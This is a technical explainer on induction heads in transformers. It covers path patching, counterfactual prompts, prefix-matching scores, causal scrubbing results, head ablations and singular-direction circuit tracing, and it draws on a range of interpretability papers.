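The vector OV₁ t(lamp) is content for the previous-token head, but in the induction head it forms part of a key and helps determine selection. Patching a single head's pattern or values does not isolate this connection between the heads. Patching the induction head's attention pattern restores the result of the match but doesn't show where the match came from. Patching the previous-token head's output changes the induction head's keys, but also its values, its queries and the input of every other later component.

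In GPT-2 small, a head in the first layer feeds into 132 later heads, each through three channels (queries, keys and values), as well as into the MLPs and the final logits. The model has 144 heads, which form 9,504 pairs in different layers and 28,512 direct connections. A single connection is therefore a much narrower unit than a head.

Some evidence suggests that training can develop the connection as a distinct part of the mechanism. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer model with one head per layer on lists of item-label pairs, each followed by one of the items, whose label the model had to give. They then studied a simplified version in which each head's output occupies its own coordinates instead of being summed with the rest. They proved that, under idealised training conditions, 19 numbers describe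 all the weights at every stage of training.

Only three of the 19 became large. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another matches the final item with the items recorded at the labels, and the last outputs the label that the second head attends to. Training these three with the other 16 held at zero gave almost the same learning curve and produced the induction head slightly earlier.

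Twelve of the 19 numbers control the second head's selection by setting how strongly it matches each part of the query with each part of the key. Induction uses one of them, the strength of the K-connection from the first head. Ablating the second head's whole selection would remove all twelve. The simplified model keeps the channels apart by design, but in an ordinary transformer the outputs of different components share the same dimensions and are harder to separate.

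### Path patching

The intervention on a connection is path patching. It replaces an earlier component's output only where one later component reads it. Let h_j be the previous-token head's output at position j in the current run and h′_j its output in a run on another prompt. To test the K-connection, a researcher gives the induction head the key

k_j = W_K (x_j − h_j + h′_j)

and leaves its queries and values as they were. The model recomputes the scores, the softmax and everything after them. The residual stream itself still contains h_j, so other components receive the output they would have received anyway.

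Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, use a similar procedure, with the average of h_j over a batch of sequences as the replacement. They credit path patching to a 2023 paper by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Normalisation complicates the subtraction because the rescaling of x_j depends on all its components together. Gibson and colleagues recompute the mean of the edited vector but keep the variance from the undisturbed run, so that the contributions of earlier components remain additive.

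A researcher also has to decide whether to hold components between the two heads fixed or let them recompute their outputs. The previous-token head may influence the induction head directly or through an MLP that transforms its output. If the researcher holds the MLP's output fixed, the patch tests only the direct connection and may show no effect even when the influence through the MLP is strong. If the MLP recomputes its output, the patch tests both routes together.

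Elhage and colleagues warn that estimating effects from gradients, which avoids running a patch for every connection, can hide the previous-token connection, because the softmax barely responds to small changes once a head puts nearly all its attention on one token. In the example above, removing the match lowers the score of "river" from 6 to 0 and its weight from 0.99 to 0.20, a fall of 0.79. The gradient at the starting point predicts a fall of only about 0.06.

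### Three counterfactual prompts

Three changes to a prompt of the form A B ... A test different parts of the mechanism. One can replace the earlier B with C, the earlier A with D, or the final A with a token E that was followed by F earlier in the prompt. In the running example, E is "seven" and F is "coat". The table shows what an idealised induction head would do in each case.

| Changed prompt | Word that induction favours | What changes for the induction head | Clean value that restores "river" |
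|---|---|---|---|
| lamp **stone** seven coat lamp | stone | Value at position 2 | Value at position 2 |
| **gate** river seven coat lamp | None | Key at position 2 | Previous-token head's output, patched into the key at position 2 |
| lamp river seven coat **seven** | coat | Query at position 5 | Query at position 5 |

Replacing "river" with "stone", the content change described earlier, leaves the record of "lamp" at position 2, so the final "lamp" still matches it. The previous-token head's record at position 3 changes from "river" to "stone", but neither word matches the final "lamp". In a real model, selection may shift a little because the key also contains the token itself, which is the upper left term in the table of scores. Comparing the attention weights in the two runs would show any such shift.

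Replacing the first "lamp" with "gate" removes the match but leaves "river" in place. The resulting prompt tests the connection between the two heads. If the account is right, patching the previous-token head's clean output into the induction head's keys should restore attention to "river". Patching the same output into the induction head's queries at the final position should have no effect, because the previous token there is "coat" in both prompts.

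The "gate" prompt also helps separate induction from simpler copying. In a one-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of 12 heads mostly raise the probability of tokens they attend to, regardless of what came before them. Such heads could still raise the probability of "river" in the "gate" prompt because the word is present. The change also leaves only one "lamp" in the text, so the logit of "lamp" is a poor comparison. The logit of "river" minus that of "seven" is a better measure, since both words occur once in each prompt.

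Replacing the final "lamp" with "seven" gives the cleanest comparison inside the model. Earlier positions cannot receive information from later ones, so the keys and values at positions 1 to 4 are the same in both runs, and only the final position differs. Its new query matches the record of "seven" at position 4, and the head copies "coat". The replacement also affects the logits directly, outside the head, because the model has learned which words usually follow "lamp" and which follow "seven". Using random words and averaging over many prompts in which they swap roles reduces this effect.

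### The previous token inside the value

So far, the value at position 2 has stood for the token "river". But the induction head computes its value from the same vector as its key, and that vector also contains the record of "lamp". At full attention, the head writes

OV₂ x₂ = OV₂ t(river) + OV₂ OV₁ t(lamp)

The second term is the output of a virtual head. Because of this term, a value patch at position 2 transfers the current token's information together with the record of the previous token, so it doesn't isolate either one. In the "gate" prompt, for instance, the value at position 2 changes even though the token there stays the same, because the record of the previous token is now "gate". If a later component reads that part of the value, the patch has an effect even though the copied word is the same.

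In Muşat and colleagues' original two-layer model, this second term has its own region of the residual stream. One of the 19 numbers in their simplified version would let the output layer read the term, but that number is not among the three that became large. The small V-composition in Elhage and colleagues' model also suggests that the term had little effect there. Neither result rules out a larger effect in deeper models, where later heads and MLPs can read what the induction head wrote. Researchers can test for this effect directly by path patching the previous-token head's output into the values alone.

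### Matching through positions

The post *Some common confusion about induction heads* points out that people use "induction head" for both the two-head mechanism and any head that shows induction on repeated random tokens. Heads of the second kind may have different connections. For example, they may match longer sequences, so that after X A B ... X A, matching both X and A strengthens the attention to B. How much of real heads' behaviour the two-head mechanism explains is a separate empirical question.

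Both the post and Elhage and colleagues mention another mechanism, available to models that add a vector for each position to the residual stream, as GPT-2 does. An early head attends from the final "lamp" to the first "lamp" and copies its position, 1. The later head uses this to form a query that matches the next position, 2, and copies "river". This connection is Q-composition, and the later head uses a record at the final position instead of one at "river". Elhage and colleagues' own models could not use this method because they supply position only to the queries and keys, not to the residual stream. Rotary position encoding, which many current models use, also supplies position only to the queries and keys.

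The three prompts change the final prediction in the same way for both mechanisms, but replacing the first "lamp" with "gate" makes them fail at different points. In the standard circuit, the key at "river" no longer matches the query. In the position-based circuit, the query is wrong because the early head no longer finds an earlier "lamp". Path patching can distinguish the two, because restoring the previous-token head's contribution to the keys repairs the standard circuit, while restoring the early head's contribution to the query repairs the position-based one. Patching the induction head's whole output would succeed in both circuits without revealing either connection.

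### Induction in masked diffusion models

Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, found a circuit that uses Q- and K-composition at the same time. They trained small attention-only diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens using the text on both sides. If the text contains X A Y, and elsewhere X and Y surround a mask, the model should fill in A. Every mask enters the model as the same vector, so that vector can't indicate which token to retrieve. The query has to come from what earlier heads write at the mask's position.

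In the first layer, one head writes the previous token at each position and another writes the next token. The mask and A therefore both receive records of X and Y. Heads in the second layer match the two records of X or the two records of Y. This match is the lower right term in the table of four score terms above, in which an earlier head supplies both the query part and the key part.

To measure the terms, Catruna and Radoi converted six trained models into versions without normalisation, so that the residual stream was an exact sum of its components. They then split the score between the mask and the source of the answer into them. Across all the induction heads they selected, the term in which the same type of first-layer head supplied both parts added between 2.7 and 8.3 to the score, while every other term stayed below 2.4. These figures alone do not show that the largest term directs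 attention, because a term that is equally large at every source would cancel in the softmax.

Ablations support the account. In the two-layer models, repeating a random sequence raised the log probability of the correct token by 3.5 to 3.9 nats (units of log probability) when the repeated copy came earlier in the text. Removing the previous-token head reduced this gain by 2.1 to 2.5 nats, and removing the next-token head reduced it by 1.6 to 2.1. But these ablations remove the records at both the mask and the source, so they cannot separate the effects of the query and key connections, and cutting either connection would remove the whole matching term.

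They also built prompts in which two sources supported different answers. One source matched only the token to the left of the mask and supported answer A, while the other matched only the token to the right and supported answer B. The models gave A and B almost equal probability. They shifted towards B without the previous-token head and towards A without the next-token head. As in the vision-language experiments, the answer shows which input the model used.

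The match extends somewhat beyond the nearest tokens. The gain was 0.03 nats with no matching neighbours, 2.28 with one on each side, and 4.29 with two on each side. Longer matches added almost nothing. Replacing a single neighbour in these models may therefore weaken the match without removing it.

### Queries and keys that pass through an MLP

Gibson and colleagues studied a form of induction based on counting. They trained two-layer transformers, with one head and one MLP in each layer, on sequences of ten possible states. A hidden table, which varied between sequences, set the probability of each state following the current one. A statistical induction head attends to all the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state and averages them. If the current state is 3, and 3 was followed earlier twice by 7 and once by 5, the average gives 7 a weight of two thirds and 5 one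 third.

In a simplified attention-only version, the second layer's score has the same four terms as the table above, each with its own strength. The strengths started at zero, and only the one for the term comparing the current state with the recorded previous state grew. That term is the K-connection, so the result agrees with what Muşat and colleagues found on a different task.

The full transformer arranged the computation differently. Gibson and colleagues divided it into 23 connections, with separate ones for queries, keys and values. They replaced what passed along each connection with its batch average, kept the connections whose replacement changed the predictions most, and tested the resulting circuit by ablating all the others together. The important connections into the second layer's queries, keys and values all came from the first MLP, which had received the current state and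 the previous one. The researchers had expected the queries to come directly from the current state and the keys directly from the first attention layer.

The first attention layer still attends to the previous state, and the second to what followed earlier occurrences of the current state. Someone looking only at attention patterns would therefore infer the standard circuit. Path patching the direct connection from the first head to the second head's keys could give a weak result, even though the first head is essential. Treating the MLP as part of the connection would solve that problem but make the unit larger.

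The MLP can also make impure values harder to separate. In the attention-only circuit, the value at "river" is the sum of a token term and a previous-token term, so a researcher can replace one and keep the other. An MLP is nonlinear and may represent the pair as a whole, in which case its output has no separate previous-token term to subtract.

When Gibson and colleagues trained the same architecture on only 32 probability tables, it learned to recognise which table had produced a sequence. As before, the first layer attended to the previous state and the first MLP combined it with the current one. But the second layer spread its attention over the whole sequence and averaged the MLP's outputs, which the second MLP used to identify the table. The record of the previous state entered through the values, and queries and keys were not matched. Ablating the first head would damage the predictions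 of both networks. Only interventions on the separate channels would show that this network uses the head's output as content, while the other uses it to select positions.

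## Testing the standard account of induction by intervention

In the standard account of induction, a previous-token head writes into an induction head's keys. Elhage and colleagues derived this account from the weights of small models. It predicts what will happen when a researcher changes each part of this circuit, but testing it requires deciding which heads count as induction heads, and researchers use the term in three ways.

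### Three definitions of an induction head

A definition by mechanism requires this two-head circuit. A definition by attention pattern requires only that the head attends from the second A to the earlier B, by any mechanism. A definition by effect requires that the head makes B more likely, or that the model gets worse at induction without the head.

*Some common confusion about induction heads* notes that a head with the right mechanism also has the right attention pattern and effect. But a head can have the right pattern and effect without the right mechanism. For example, the position-based circuit produces the same attention and prediction without a previous-token head.

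The most widely used definition of an induction head comes from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). The definition had to work in large models with MLPs, where the weights are much harder to analyse, so it relies on two properties that a head shows on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The first is prefix matching, which means attending to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. The second is copying, which means raising the logit of the attended token.

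### The prefix-matching and copying scores

To score prefix matching, Olsson and colleagues draw 25 random tokens, repeat the sequence four times and put a start-of-sequence token in front. They then average the attention from each token to the tokens that followed its earlier copies. Their written recipe instead describes attention to the tokens before those copies, but they explain elsewhere that the target is the token induction would predict. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.01.

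The copying test uses 25 random tokens without repetition. It converts the head's output directly into logits, subtracts the average logit and sets negative values to zero. The score is the share of the remaining increase that goes to the attended token, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. A head that raised all 25 tokens equally would score close to −1.

Prefix matching depends on the QK circuit and copying on the OV circuit, so the two scores separately measure where a head attends and what it writes. In small attention-only models, both correlate well with measures computed from the weights. Neither score involves an intervention, though. The copying score also counts only the direct path from the head to the logits, so it can underrate a head if later layers transform its output.

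Olsson and colleagues give the scores of three heads in a model with 13 billion parameters:

| Head | Prefix matching | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 |

All three qualify as induction heads, but they behave differently on meaningful text. When a prompt gives the same sentence in English, French and German, the translation head attends to the word in an earlier version that corresponds to the next word, even when the word order differs. It doesn't always raise the logit of the correct translation directly, and Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers complete the translation.

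The test of the pattern-matching head used lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, the head gave about 65 per cent of its attention to earlier lines of the same type, even when a line of another type shared a word with the current one.

*Some common confusion about induction heads* argues that random tokens remove every useful cue except repetition, so a head that normally does something more complicated may just do induction. In GPT-2 small, four heads from the IOI circuit rank in the top tenth on both scores, but the scores don't distinguish their two roles. Two of the heads act early in the circuit. The other two copy the correct name, and the early heads' output reaches them only through another group of heads.

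The scores can also miss heads that use context. In a comment below the post, its author describes replacing the distant context in one head's input with text from another document. Doing this to some heads in GPT-2 small raised the loss considerably even though their induction scores were low, and it is unknown what those heads do.

### Induction heads and in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues used their definition to investigate the much broader claim that induction heads might produce most in-context learning. They defined in-context learning as a model predicting tokens late in a text better than early ones, and measured it as the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts.

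"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" examines 34 transformers at many points during training. It measures in-context learning by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of the context than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. Induction heads appeared in the same period. One-layer models developed no induction heads and little in-context learning.

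This evidence is correlational. Olsson and colleagues point out that models may learn at this stage to combine layers in general, which would allow induction heads and other mechanisms to develop together. They also had only 14 or 15 checkpoints for their larger models, which makes a coincidence in timing less surprising.

They then changed the architecture before training. In the modified models, each head mixes the key at each position with the key at the position before it:

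k_j ← σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}

Each head learns a number α, which σ maps to a value between 0 and 1. In "lamp river seven coat lamp", the key at "river" now contains part of the key for "lamp", so one head can find the match without help from an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual.

The result suggests that induction requires keys to contain information about the previous token, and that a previous-token head is just one way to supply it. But the intervention affects all of training, so it tests what a model needs to learn induction rather than which heads a trained model uses.

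### Removing heads while keeping attention fixed

For the third kind of evidence, Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads in their small models. They ran each model once to record all its attention patterns, then again with one head's output set to zero and every pattern fixed at its recorded value. They call this a pattern-preserving ablation.

As in Elhage and colleagues' test of virtual heads, fixing the attention patterns preserves what a head contributes to later heads' queries and keys. A previous-token head can therefore have a small measured effect even though induction depends on it, while nearly all the effect is attributed to the induction head.

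In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from the induction heads. Removing most other heads increased measured in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues explain that a model can predict some tokens from either general knowledge of language or the context, so when its general knowledge is damaged, more of its predictive ability comes from the context.

With attention patterns fixed, the logits of an attention-only model are nearly a sum of separate terms from each head, so ablation is a principled way to measure each head's contribution. In models with MLPs, the logits no longer separate this way. Removing a head can disrupt an MLP that relied only on the head's average output, or have little effect because the MLP can use either of two heads. Olsson and colleagues therefore treat ablations in these models as only suggestive evidence that induction heads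 are the main mechanism of in-context learning. They did not ablate heads in their larger models because testing every head would have taken too much compute.

They rate their strongest evidence for each claim as follows:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
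| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

According to "In-context Learning and Induction Heads", the most compelling alternative for large models is that other heads that depend on composition form at the same time as induction heads. Larger models have more heads, so these other mechanisms could together contribute more to in-context learning than induction does.

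### Replacing attention with an idealised pattern

The ablations show that induction heads matter in small models, but they don't test the standard account of how those heads work. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described a more direct test in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. His group took two-layer attention-only models and replaced one head's attention scores with the scores the account predicts. They then compared the resulting rise in loss with the rise from ablating the head.

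Making the previous-token head attend exactly one position back recovered 99 per cent of the loss difference. Restricting the induction head's attention to the first token and exact matches of the form A B ... A recovered about 65 per cent. Adding matches of two tokens, as in A B C ... A B, recovered another 10 per cent.

A one-line rule almost completely describes where the previous-token head attends. About a quarter of the induction head's benefit, however, depends on attention that the improved rule doesn't capture. The researchers wrote the attention scores in by hand, so the test does not show how the head computes them.

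### Causal scrubbing

Redwood researchers addressed that question with a method called causal scrubbing. It starts with a hypothesis about which parts of a computation affect the output. Wherever an activation is irrelevant under the hypothesis, the researchers replace it with the corresponding activation from another text. If the hypothesis is correct, the model should perform as well as before.

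Their model had two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLPs. It supplied positional information to the queries and keys but not to the values. They used attention patterns to identify one previous-token head in the first layer and two induction heads in the second.

They measured the loss only on predictions that follow certain tokens. To choose these tokens, they compared two simple predictors. One used only how often each token follows another in the corpus, while the other also favoured tokens that had followed the current one earlier in the same text. They chose a token if the second predictor was better on average at predicting what came after it. They did not check whether induction would help in any particular example.

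Each example had one partner text, which supplied all the replacements. With the outputs of both induction heads taken from the partner text, the loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213. The researchers used this difference of 0.053 as their scale:

share recovered = (0.213 − loss) / 0.053

A hypothesis scores 100 per cent if the replacements do no damage and 0 per cent if they do as much damage as replacing the induction heads' outputs entirely. Scores can fall outside this range.

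The first hypothesis was the standard account, in which each channel has a single source. In this account, the induction heads' queries and values depend only on the vector of the token at their own position, and their keys depend only on the previous-token head, which always reads from the previous position. To test the claim about queries in the running example, one would build the query at the final "lamp" from the vector for "lamp" and all the first-layer heads' outputs from the partner text.

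The claim about values recovered 90 per cent of the loss difference, the claim about keys 79 per cent and the claim about queries 51 per cent. With all the replacements made together, the share fell to 35 per cent, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. The researchers then revised the hypothesis several times:

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
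| 1. Add all first-layer heads, with attention from the partner text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Leave four first-layer heads intact for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. Treat three of these heads as reading only the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| 5. Allow for exceptions in the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

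The first revision reflects that heads often attend partly to their own position. At "lamp", several first-layer heads therefore add transformed copies of "lamp" to the residual stream, and the induction heads learn to read the original and the copies together. The researchers kept these contributions but weighted them with attention patterns from the partner text. This raised the share for queries from 51 to 76 per cent, so the queries depend on the OV circuits of first-layer heads even when the attention patterns come from unrelated text.

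The second revision allows matches longer than one token. Using the current token and the two before it captured nearly all of the benefit of longer matches.

The third revision concerns three first-layer heads that often attend to every earlier copy of the current token. In the first layer, all copies of a token have the same value because position does not enter the values, so attending to an earlier "lamp" produces the same output as attending to the current one. But an attention pattern from the partner text points to positions where "lamp" doesn't occur, which changes the output. Leaving these heads and the previous-token head unmodified recovered 91 per cent.

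That hypothesis specifies little about the four heads it leaves intact. The fourth revision is more specific. It splits the output of each of the three copy-seeking heads into two parts. The first is what the head would write if it attended only to the current token, and the second is the remainder, which is taken from the partner text. The share for queries barely changed, which supports the idea that these heads mostly rewrite the current token, however widely their attention spreads. The overall share fell to 86 per cent, mainly because the keys again used the previous-token head's attention from the partner text.

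The last revision accounts for the fact that the previous-token head sometimes attends elsewhere, for instance when the previous token is "a" or part of a curly quotation mark. In "I've", where the apostrophe takes up two tokens, the head attends from "ve" back to "I". The researchers wrote a short rule that labels each position as typical or atypical, and exchanged attention patterns only between positions with the same label.

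In every row of the table, the combined share is within two percentage points of the product of the three separate shares. For the standard account, that product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36. Each omission seems to remove a roughly constant fraction of the benefit left by the others, so testing the channels one at a time can make an incomplete account look better than it is.

### What the recovered share means

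The Redwood researchers concluded that the standard account was "quite incorrect" for these heads. The disagreement is about how to interpret the figure of 35 per cent, which did not surprise them. When they asked some of the researchers behind the induction heads paper to guess the figure, the guesses were roughly right.

*Some common confusion about induction heads* suggests that the standard mechanism may still be the best short description. It predicts that this mechanism's paths would recover the most loss if only one path into each channel were kept. It leaves open whether the standard account is mostly true with details missing or only a small part of what the heads do.

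The percentage is not enough to choose between these readings, because it does not measure how much the standard mechanism contributes. As in any resample ablation, the replacements also add information from the partner text. In the query test, the replacement first-layer outputs describe a different token, so the altered query may partly match that token instead of "lamp". This interference could account for some of the missing 49 points. Mean ablation would have avoided inserting a specific wrong token, and comparing the two results would show how much the interference matters.

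A high percentage can be just as hard to interpret. Testing the hypothesis that every activation matters would involve no replacements, so it would recover 100 per cent without explaining anything. The researchers therefore continued after reaching 91 per cent and accepted a lower percentage for a more specific hypothesis. The percentage also depends on which tokens they evaluated, and it was lower when they used all tokens.

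Comparing the revisions is more informative than looking at any single score. The comparison shows that a circuit consisting of one previous-token head and the induction heads omits components that the queries depend on, and that much of their contribution comes from a fixed rewriting of the current token. Describing this contribution requires the OV circuits of several first-layer heads but hardly any of the variation in where those heads attend.

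### The top induction head and the MLP beside it

More recent experiments have tested how well attention scores predict the effect of removing a head. *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) examined eight small models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. In every model, the head with the highest prefix-matching score had a score of at least 0.869. Saldaña Ulloa set that head's output to zero and measured how much worse the model became at completing a copied sequence, then repeated the test with 24 randomly chosen heads.

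The effect of the top head was significant in OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, but weak or not significant in the GPT-2 models. With 24 random heads, the lowest p-value the test can produce is 1/25, or 0.04, and all three significant results had this value. Saldaña Ulloa also did not correct for testing several models, so the results are fairly weak evidence of an effect in any one model.

A head's near-perfect attention pattern doesn't guarantee that the model depends on that head. Other heads may do the same job, in which case the unit to intervene on would be the group. Ablating one head at a time cannot distinguish this case from one where later layers barely use the head's output.

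Saldaña Ulloa also removed the MLP in the same layer as the top head. This damaged copying about as much as removing the head, or more. In Pythia-70M, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head. The comparison shows that a large ablation effect is not specific to heads that look like induction heads. It does not show that the MLP performs induction, because an MLP is a much larger component than one head, and setting its whole output to zero disturbs the input to every later layer.

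Pythia-160M predicts real words better than impossible strings of letters. In a further test, removing its top induction head barely changed this difference, which went from 4.32 to 4.36 bits per byte. This is some evidence that the removal had a specific effect and did not simply damage the model in general.

### Heads that lose the pattern but keep their effect

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) found the opposite mismatch, in which heads without the attention pattern matter for induction. Xu followed three models through training: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters for each token. The test sequences contained A B once among random tokens and ended in A. Xu screened heads by attention pattern alone, selecting those whose attention from the final A to B was at least 50 times their attention to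 other positions.

Induction appeared early in all three models, but the heads that passed the screen changed. Of all the heads that passed at first or at the end, only about a third passed both times. In OLMo, the difference came entirely from heads that began passing later, while in the other two models some of the strongest early heads stopped passing.

To test whether the heads that no longer passed the screen still mattered, Xu set their outputs to zero at the end of training and measured how often the model's top prediction was B. The table also includes one head that never passed the screen.

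| Heads removed | Ratio of attention to B | Later role | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, three heads | Fell | Attention sinks | +0.3 |
| OLMoE, layer 10, head 2 | 59 to 20 | Attention sink | −0.3 |
| OLMoE, layer 6, head 1 | 156 to 1 | Attends to earlier copies of the current token | −3.1 |
| OLMoE, layer 3, head 15 | Never above 1 | Attends to earlier copies of the current token | −3.2 |

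When the three Pythia heads first passed the screen, removing them lowered accuracy by 10.2 points. By the end of training, they attended mostly to the first token, and removing them had no harmful effect. The two OLMoE heads that attend from the final A to the earlier A remained important. For comparison with the layer 3 head, removing random heads from the same layer lowered accuracy by only about 0.5 points on average.

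These figures need some caution. The models' accuracy on the test was only about 4 to 5 per cent by the end of training, so a three-point loss removes most of a small ability. Xu estimated the variation among random heads from just four to eight samples. A former induction head took on the new role only in OLMoE, and Xu studied one training run of each model.

Xu interprets the heads that find earlier copies as a step in the induction circuit. But the standard circuit has no such step, because the match between the final A and the record at B already locates the earlier occurrence. The position-based circuit does find the earlier A first, and the result enters the induction head's queries. The heads could also resemble the copy-seeking heads in Redwood's model, which mostly rewrite the current token. Ablating a whole head can't distinguish these possibilities, but path patching its output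 into each of the induction heads' channels could.

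## Directions and features inside a single head

Path patching confines an intervention to one channel between two heads, but that channel can still carry several unrelated signals. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) describes an early-layer head in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that does three jobs. When the year 1776 is split into the tokens "1" and "776", the head attends from the second to the first. When a long word is split into tokens, it attends from a later piece to an earlier one, such as from "ability" to "interpret". At a line break, it attends to the previous line break, which helps the model compute the width of the current line. The head's queries, keys and outputs form a separate cluster for each job.

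Setting this head's output to zero would disrupt all three jobs, and the measured effect would depend on which of them the test prompts required. The head can keep the jobs separate because its output has many dimensions. It can write information about years in one direction and about line width in another, and later components can read either one. An MLP neuron writes along only one direction, so its output alone doesn't distinguish one job from another.

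To divide a head into smaller units, researchers take directions either from its weight matrices or from a separately trained set of features.

### One product per direction

Singular value decomposition rewrites a matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, each built from just two vectors. For a QK circuit,

QK = Σ_n σ_n u_n v_nᵀ

The vectors u_n have length one and are at right angles to each other, and the same holds for the v_n. The singular value σ_n sets the size of each term. The score for destination i and source j, before the division by √d_k, becomes a sum of products:

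score_ij = x_iᵀ QK x_j = Σ_n σ_n (u_n · x_i)(v_n · x_j)

In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, but each head's queries and keys have only 64, so the sum over singular directions has at most 64 terms. Rotating the queries and keys together changes their coordinates but not the singular directions, which depend only on the product of the query and key weight matrices.

Suppose a head has only three directions, and compare its query at the final "lamp" with its key at "river":

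| Direction | Singular value | Query component | Key component | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 4 | −1.0 | 0.3 | −1.2 |

The score is 5.8, and nearly all of it comes from direction 2, even though that direction has the smallest singular value. A term is large only when both positions have a sizeable component along its directions, so most terms can be small for a given pair of tokens even if the matrix weights all its directions about equally.

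In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) separate signal from noise by discarding the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. In the example, directions 1 and 3 add to −0.2, so only direction 2 remains. For heads in GPT-2 small that put more than half their attention on one source, this rule usually left 20 terms or fewer, and often two or three.

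These low counts alone are weak evidence, because the rule lets positive and negative terms cancel. It would typically keep only a few of 64 random numbers that happen to have a positive sum. The recurrence of the same directions is more persuasive. Head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6, counting from zero) used about the same six directions across 256 IOI prompts.

Franco and Crovella suggest why training might produce this. Among rank-one matrices of a fixed norm, the one that gives a pair of vectors the highest score has its two directions aligned with them. A head that often matches one feature with another would therefore benefit from a singular direction aligned with each. A head that compares whole tokens would need many directions, and head 3.0, which attends to earlier copies of the current token, uses a broad set of them.

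The previous-token head 4.11 uses mainly one direction, which may supply most of the score but can't produce the whole attention pattern. To attend from position 3 to position 2, the head needs a larger key component along this direction at position 2 than at position 3. To attend from position 4 to position 3, it needs the opposite, but the keys are the same in both cases. Unless the query component changes sign between positions 3 and 4, other directions must make the previous position score higher than its neighbours, even if they add little to its score.

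### Tracing a signal to the head that wrote it

In the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found, name-mover heads copy the correct name to the end of the sentence. S-inhibition heads write a signal at the last position that steers the name movers away from the repeated name. Researchers can use singular directions to find such connections without patching every pair of heads.

The residual stream is a sum of earlier outputs, so one can calculate how much each earlier head supplies along the directions that a later head uses. If the earlier head writes o at the destination, Franco and Crovella measure its contribution as

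c = Σ_n √σ_n (u_n · o)

where the sum covers only the directions that remain after the noise rule. For the source position, v_n replaces u_n. The square root divides each singular value equally between the two sides.

When Franco and Crovella included all 64 directions, many earlier heads seemed to contribute to the name movers 9.9 and 10.0, and the S-inhibition heads did not stand out. When they used only the selected directions, the S-inhibition head 8.6 stood out for both name movers. They then worked backwards from three name movers, keeping at each step the smallest set of heads that supplied 70 per cent of the contributions. They reduced the resulting graph to its most frequent connections. About half of the heads in the reduced graph belonged to the published circuit, and these made up 69 per cent of that circuit's heads.

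To test a connection, they took the part of the earlier head's output that lies along the selected directions and either subtracted it from the residual stream or added it a second time. A local intervention changed only the input to one later head, while a global intervention passed the change to every later component. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an equal number of random directions that the later head was not using. They measured the effect on the logit difference.

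Subtracting the signal lowered this difference for almost all the connections tested, and adding it again raised the difference. General damage to the model would be unlikely to worsen performance in one case and improve it in the other. The local edits were also small, with a cosine similarity between the original and edited vectors generally above 0.999 and a change in length typically below 1 per cent. The random control is less informative because it matches the number of directions but not necessarily the size of the change.

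A trace based on one score ignores competition between sources, however. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for the low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to a particular token. Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, a poster on the same work, define relative attention as

relative attention = score of the chosen source − average score of the other sources

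Relative attention, like the attention weights, does not change when every score rises by the same amount. It is also linear in the scores, so it splits exactly into contributions from singular directions and earlier components. The method selects the fewest directions that account for relative attention, then the fewest components that write along those directions.

The average can still misrepresent the softmax. With scores of 4, 4 and −8, the first source has a relative attention of 6 and a weight of about one half. Lowering the third score to −20 doubles the first source's relative attention to 12 but barely changes its weight, because the third source already had almost no weight.

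*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with ACC++, a method that works with the attention weight itself. Each candidate signal is the output of one earlier component along one singular direction. ACC++ ranks the candidates by integrated gradients, which estimates an input's effect by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input's actual value. It then removes candidates one at a time, highest-ranked first, recomputing the softmax after each removal, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates become edges in a graph for that prompt.

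On IOI, this reduced the average graph in GPT-2 small from 639 edges under the 2025 method to 154, and the graph in Gemma-2 2B from 7,086 edges to 215. Most of the signals used a single singular direction. Ablating groups of these signals on IOI often changed the model's performance, even though the residual stream before and after the edit had a cosine similarity close to 0.99.

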